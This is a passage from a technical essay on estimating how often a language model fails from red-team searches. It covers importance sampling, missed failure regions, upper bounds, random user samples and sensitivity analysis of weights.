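Sachdeva and colleagues also consider filling the gap with predictions. A red team could do this with the same sort of failure predictor used in a doubly robust estimate. But a predictor trained only on kinds C and D would be extrapolating to everyday requests. If it predicted a failure rate of 0.001 for kind A instead of 0.0001, that error alone would add 0.0008 to the estimate, more than the true overall failure rate.

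### Samplers that miss a region without warning

Overlap holds formally for an attacker model that samples from its whole vocabulary. It can still fail in practice, because 1,000 attempts may include nothing like an everyday request.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a simple case of this. A system receives one random number from the standard normal distribution and fails if the number is at least γ or at most −kγ. The tester centres the search on γ and weights the results exactly. The estimator is unbiased, but unless the number of draws grows exponentially with γ, the estimate settles near the probability of numbers at or above γ alone, and the error calculated from the sample stays small.

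With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system also fails at −3 or below. The true failure rate is 0.00138, and nearly all of it comes from this lower region, which the search neglects. With 10,000 draws, the estimate would be about 0.00003, or 44 times too low, with a reported standard error of about 2% of its value. Only about one draw in 800 billion lands in the neglected region, and the estimator is right on average only because such a draw has an enormous weight.

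Tests on simulated machines have produced the same error. An inverted pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and a sampler may learn to cause only one of these. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compared estimates from such samplers with failure rates measured by millions of plain simulations. Each result below comes from ten runs on a pendulum that fails about twice in 100,000 trials.

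| Study | Sampler | Average error | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corso and colleagues | One learned proposal | −51% | ±2 points |
| Corso and colleagues | Two learned proposals | −4% | ±12 points |
| Delecki and colleagues | Cross-entropy method | −54% | ±5 points |
| Delecki and colleagues | Their new method | −4% | ±6 points |

The runs with the worst errors agreed closely with one another. Independent campaigns give a red team a valid standard error, but they cannot reveal failures that every campaign misses.

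Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that testers often worry too much about missed regions. If the failure region at the other end began at −6 instead of −3, ignoring it would lower the estimate by only 0.003%. They prove that in a wide class of problems, covering the most likely failure region is enough because the others become negligible as failures get rarer. They also warn that missing regions can cause underestimation, and recommend the stricter criterion when testers can find all the regions.

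Their argument depends on the search having found the most likely region. Red-teamers have little reason to look there, because they work on unusual prompts and users mostly write ordinary ones. The estimate from a search confined to kind D would converge to 0.00005, less than a tenth of the true rate.

### Giving up an exact estimate for an upper bound

Arief and colleagues use dominating points to guard against missed regions. When the inputs follow a bell curve, the first dominating point is the most likely input on which the system fails. A flat boundary through that point divides the space in two. If the bell curve is round, the boundary is at right angles to the line from the curve's centre to the point. If any failures remain on the centre's side of the boundary, the most likely of them is the next dominating point, and the process repeats until every failure lies beyond at least one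 boundary. Sampling from a mixture of proposals, one centred on each dominating point, limits the relative error.

Finding all these points requires knowing where the system fails, which is the original problem. Arief and colleagues therefore settle for a relaxed efficiency certificate, which requires

P(estimate < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ

for a chosen tolerance ε and a small probability δ. The estimate may be far too high, but it will rarely be much too low. The number of runs must also grow slowly as failures become rarer, at most as a power of log(1/μ).

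Their method, Deep-PrAE, assumes that failure is orthogonally monotone. If the system fails on an input, it must also fail on every input that is at least as extreme in all respects. It follows that one passed test clears all milder inputs. If a car avoids a crash when the driver ahead brakes at strengths 3 and 5, it would also avoid one at strengths 2 and 4. The method has three steps:

1. Test inputs from any search and mark everything that the passed tests clear.
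2. Train a neural network to separate safe inputs from failures, then adjust its threshold until it calls an input safe only if a passed test has cleared it.
3. Treat every other input as a failure, find the dominating points of this enlarged failure set, and estimate its probability by importance sampling.

The enlarged set contains every true failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure rate. A poor neural network makes the bound looser but still valid.

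In a two-dimensional test with two failure regions, a sampler with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Deep-PrAE started from the same sampler's results, and its upper and lower bounds contained the true probability at every setting, including one where that probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) adds a test in which the system fails everywhere outside a five-dimensional ball and so has infinitely many dominating points. Samplers with as many as 75 bell curves still underestimated the probability, while Deep-PrAE again gave valid upper bounds. For a random walk, its bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

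The driving test simulated a car following another for 60 seconds while the driver ahead made 15 random changes of speed. Deep-PrAE needed about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds, to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, a task that would take plain simulation 3.7 months. Two standard methods gave stable estimates that Arief and colleagues judge to be too low. With no measured crash rate for comparison, they infer the error from higher estimates by other methods, which can also be too low. The pendulum results are stronger evidence that a sampler can miss half the failures without anyone noticing.

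It is hard to see how Deep-PrAE could work on prompts. It requires a known input distribution with a convenient formula, which developers lack for users' prompts. It also requires ordering inputs from mild to extreme so that a model that fails on one input also fails on every more extreme one, but a model may refuse an elaborate request yet comply with a plain one. Arief and colleagues suggest learning a representation with this property, called orthogonal monotonicity, but have not tried it. A red team could test a proposed ordering by looking for pairs in which the model fails on the milder prompt and passes the more extreme one. A single reliable pair would invalidate the guarantee, which allows no exceptions.

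### Adding a random sample

Counting every untested case as a failure gives a useful upper bound on the failure rate only if untested cases make up a small share of use. Evaluators can test those cases directly with a random sample of users' prompts.

Suppose the team that searched only kinds C and D also runs the model on 3,000 random prompts and sees no failures on prompts of kinds A and B. By the rule of three, these two kinds contribute at most 0.001 to the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Adding the weighted estimate for C and D gives about 0.0015, roughly twice the true rate.

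That sum leaves out several uncertainties. The weighted part has its own sampling error, and using its 95% upper limit raises the total to about 0.0017. Two separate 95% limits guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. The calculation also assumes exact weights, no selection bias within kinds, a reliable judge and future use that resembles past use. The team must decide before seeing the results which prompts count as out of reach, or it could reclassify an awkward failure.

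The team would also need some luck, since the chance of seeing no failures of kind A or B in 3,000 random prompts is about 58%. One failure would raise the limit for those kinds to about 0.0016 and the total to 0.0021.

The search improves the bound somewhat. The same 3,000 prompts would typically include two failures of kinds C and D. A team that used only this random sample would get an upper limit of about 0.0021, compared with 0.0017 if it combined the sample with the search. With 30,000 random prompts, direct counting would estimate the true rate to within 21%, and the combined method would estimate it to within 17%.

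Combining the two helps much more when the search misses only a small part of use. If the missing prompts make up share g of the target and the model passes all m random prompts drawn from that part, they add at most about 3g/m to the failure rate. For example, if the search missed only kind B, which makes up 9% of use, passing 3,000 random prompts of that kind could bound the missing contribution at 0.00009. Good-Turing estimates cannot replace this sample, because they describe the search and not real use.

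### Mixing random draws into the search

Instead of keeping the random sample separate, a team can build it into the search, as in the defensive sampling that Kim and colleagues used on maths problems. If random draws make up a fraction λ of the attempts, the weight of any attempt becomes

p(x) / [λp(x) + (1 − λ)q(x)].

This guarantees overlap, because the search can now produce anything users write.

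If the team that tried only kinds C and D replaces half of its 1,000 attempts with random draws, its estimate averages exactly 0.000725. The standard deviation rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006, but the larger figure better reflects the uncertainty because it includes failures of kinds A and B, which the old search could not encounter.

Mixing removes the bias, but it doesn't make a typical estimate more accurate. The 500 random draws include a failure of kind A or B in only about 9% of runs, and each such failure adds 0.002 to the estimate. The other 91% of runs give an estimate near 0.000545, just as before. The team should therefore still report a bound for the kinds with no observed failures, which is about 0.006 for 500 random draws.

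The original search, which tried all four kinds, has the same weakness. It made about 50 attempts of kind A, and 50 passes rule out only failure rates above 6%. Since kind A makes up nine-tenths of use, its contribution could be as high as 0.054.

Corso and colleagues found that defensive sampling brought no improvement on the pendulum. They suggest that the random draws never produced a failure. Failures on the pendulum are so rare that even a full budget of 50,000 random draws would produce only about one.

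### If the weights may be wrong

All of this assumes that the weights are right for the prompts the search did reach. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result could change if those weights were wrong by a limited amount.

If the true weight of each prompt could be anywhere from a third of to three times its estimated weight, the plain estimate of 0.000545 becomes a range from 0.00018 to 0.0016. This range does not account for kinds of prompts the search never tried, because they contribute zero to the estimate and tripling zero leaves it at zero. Adding the 0.001 from the random sample raises the upper end to 0.0026.

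The range is wider for the self-normalised estimator because errors in the numerator and denominator can compound. In a typical run of the original search, tripling the weights of the failures and cutting those of the passes to a third would give 0.0049, nine times the estimate. Requiring the weights to average 1 removes the extra width and restores the upper limit of 0.0016. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses known facts about a population in the same way to narrow such ranges.

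A limit on the errors is useful only if the team already has reasonable weights. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) starts from a method that uses no estimated weights and assumes only a maximum ratio between the largest and smallest weights. The paper applies it to 847 Chilean students from an ethnic minority who took a national test and scored 502 on average. With a maximum ratio of 9, the average for the whole group had to lie between 410 and 591. For a red team with 220 failures in 1,000 attempts, the same ratio gives a failure rate between 3% and 72%, which excludes the true 0.07%. The exact weights in the example differ by a factor of 72,000, and a ratio that large would allow almost any failure rate.

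### What the factor means and how to justify it

Limits on estimated weights come from causal inference, where they are called the marginal sensitivity model. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) applies the model to studies with missing data. The model compares the odds that a person's outcome is observed, given their recorded characteristics, with the odds given both those characteristics and the outcome. It assumes that the ratio of the two odds lies between 1/Λ and Λ. If Λ = 1, then among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether the outcome is observed does not depend on what it is.

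This has a simple interpretation for red-teaming. Pool the search's prompts with a reference sample, as for the classifier, and let r_k and s_k again be the failure rates of users' prompts and the search's prompts in feature cell k. Learning that a prompt makes the model fail multiplies the odds that it came from the search by

s_k / r_k.

So Λ = 3 assumes that, among prompts with the same features, the red team's prompts fail at most three times as often as users' prompts and at least a third as often. The same limits apply to how often they pass. In the earlier example of hand-picked kind-C prompts, the ratio is 5, so a range based on Λ = 3 would have been too narrow for that kind.

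Because s_k usually exceeds r_k, the true contribution of the kinds the red team tried is more likely to be below the estimate than above it. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) considers a version of the model with separate upper and lower limits, which would suit this asymmetry.

A team can also work backwards from a decision and ask how large an error in the weights would change it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the first formal analysis of this type, in 1959, concerned the theory that a genetic predisposition explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. The predisposition would have had to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed unlikely. If a developer can accept a failure rate of 0.001, the estimate of 0.000545 no longer supports release if the weights are too small by a factor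 of more than 1.8. This calculation leaves out the kinds of failure that the search missed.

*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) proposes choosing the factor by limiting the effect of unrecorded variables to a multiple of the effect of recorded ones. A red team could leave out a known feature, recompute the weights and see how much they change. When kind C contained plain and elaborate prompts, ignoring the wording made the weight of an elaborate prompt about 21 times too large. If one recorded feature matters that much, a factor of 3 for everything unrecorded looks too small.

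A single factor for every prompt may also be too strict, because a few prompts could have very wrong weights while most are nearly right. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Zhao, 2022) limits the average size of the error instead of the largest error, which can give tighter ranges. The team would still have to justify the limit it chose.

De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, object that a factor calibrated from observational data alone can differ from the true one by any amount. They test possible factors against a randomised trial. If the trial's result falls outside the range a factor allows by more than chance can explain, that factor is too small. The smallest factor that passes is a lower bound on the true one.

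A random sample of users' prompts can serve as the trial. Suppose the model fails on 100 of the red team's 400 prompts of kind C and on five of 99 users' prompts of that kind. These counts rule out any factor below about 2 for kind C. They don't set a maximum for other kinds, and 10,000 random prompts would contain only about one of kind D. This hardly matters in the example, because kind D makes up only 0.0001 of use, so even failing on every such prompt would add no more than 0.0001 to the overall failure rate.
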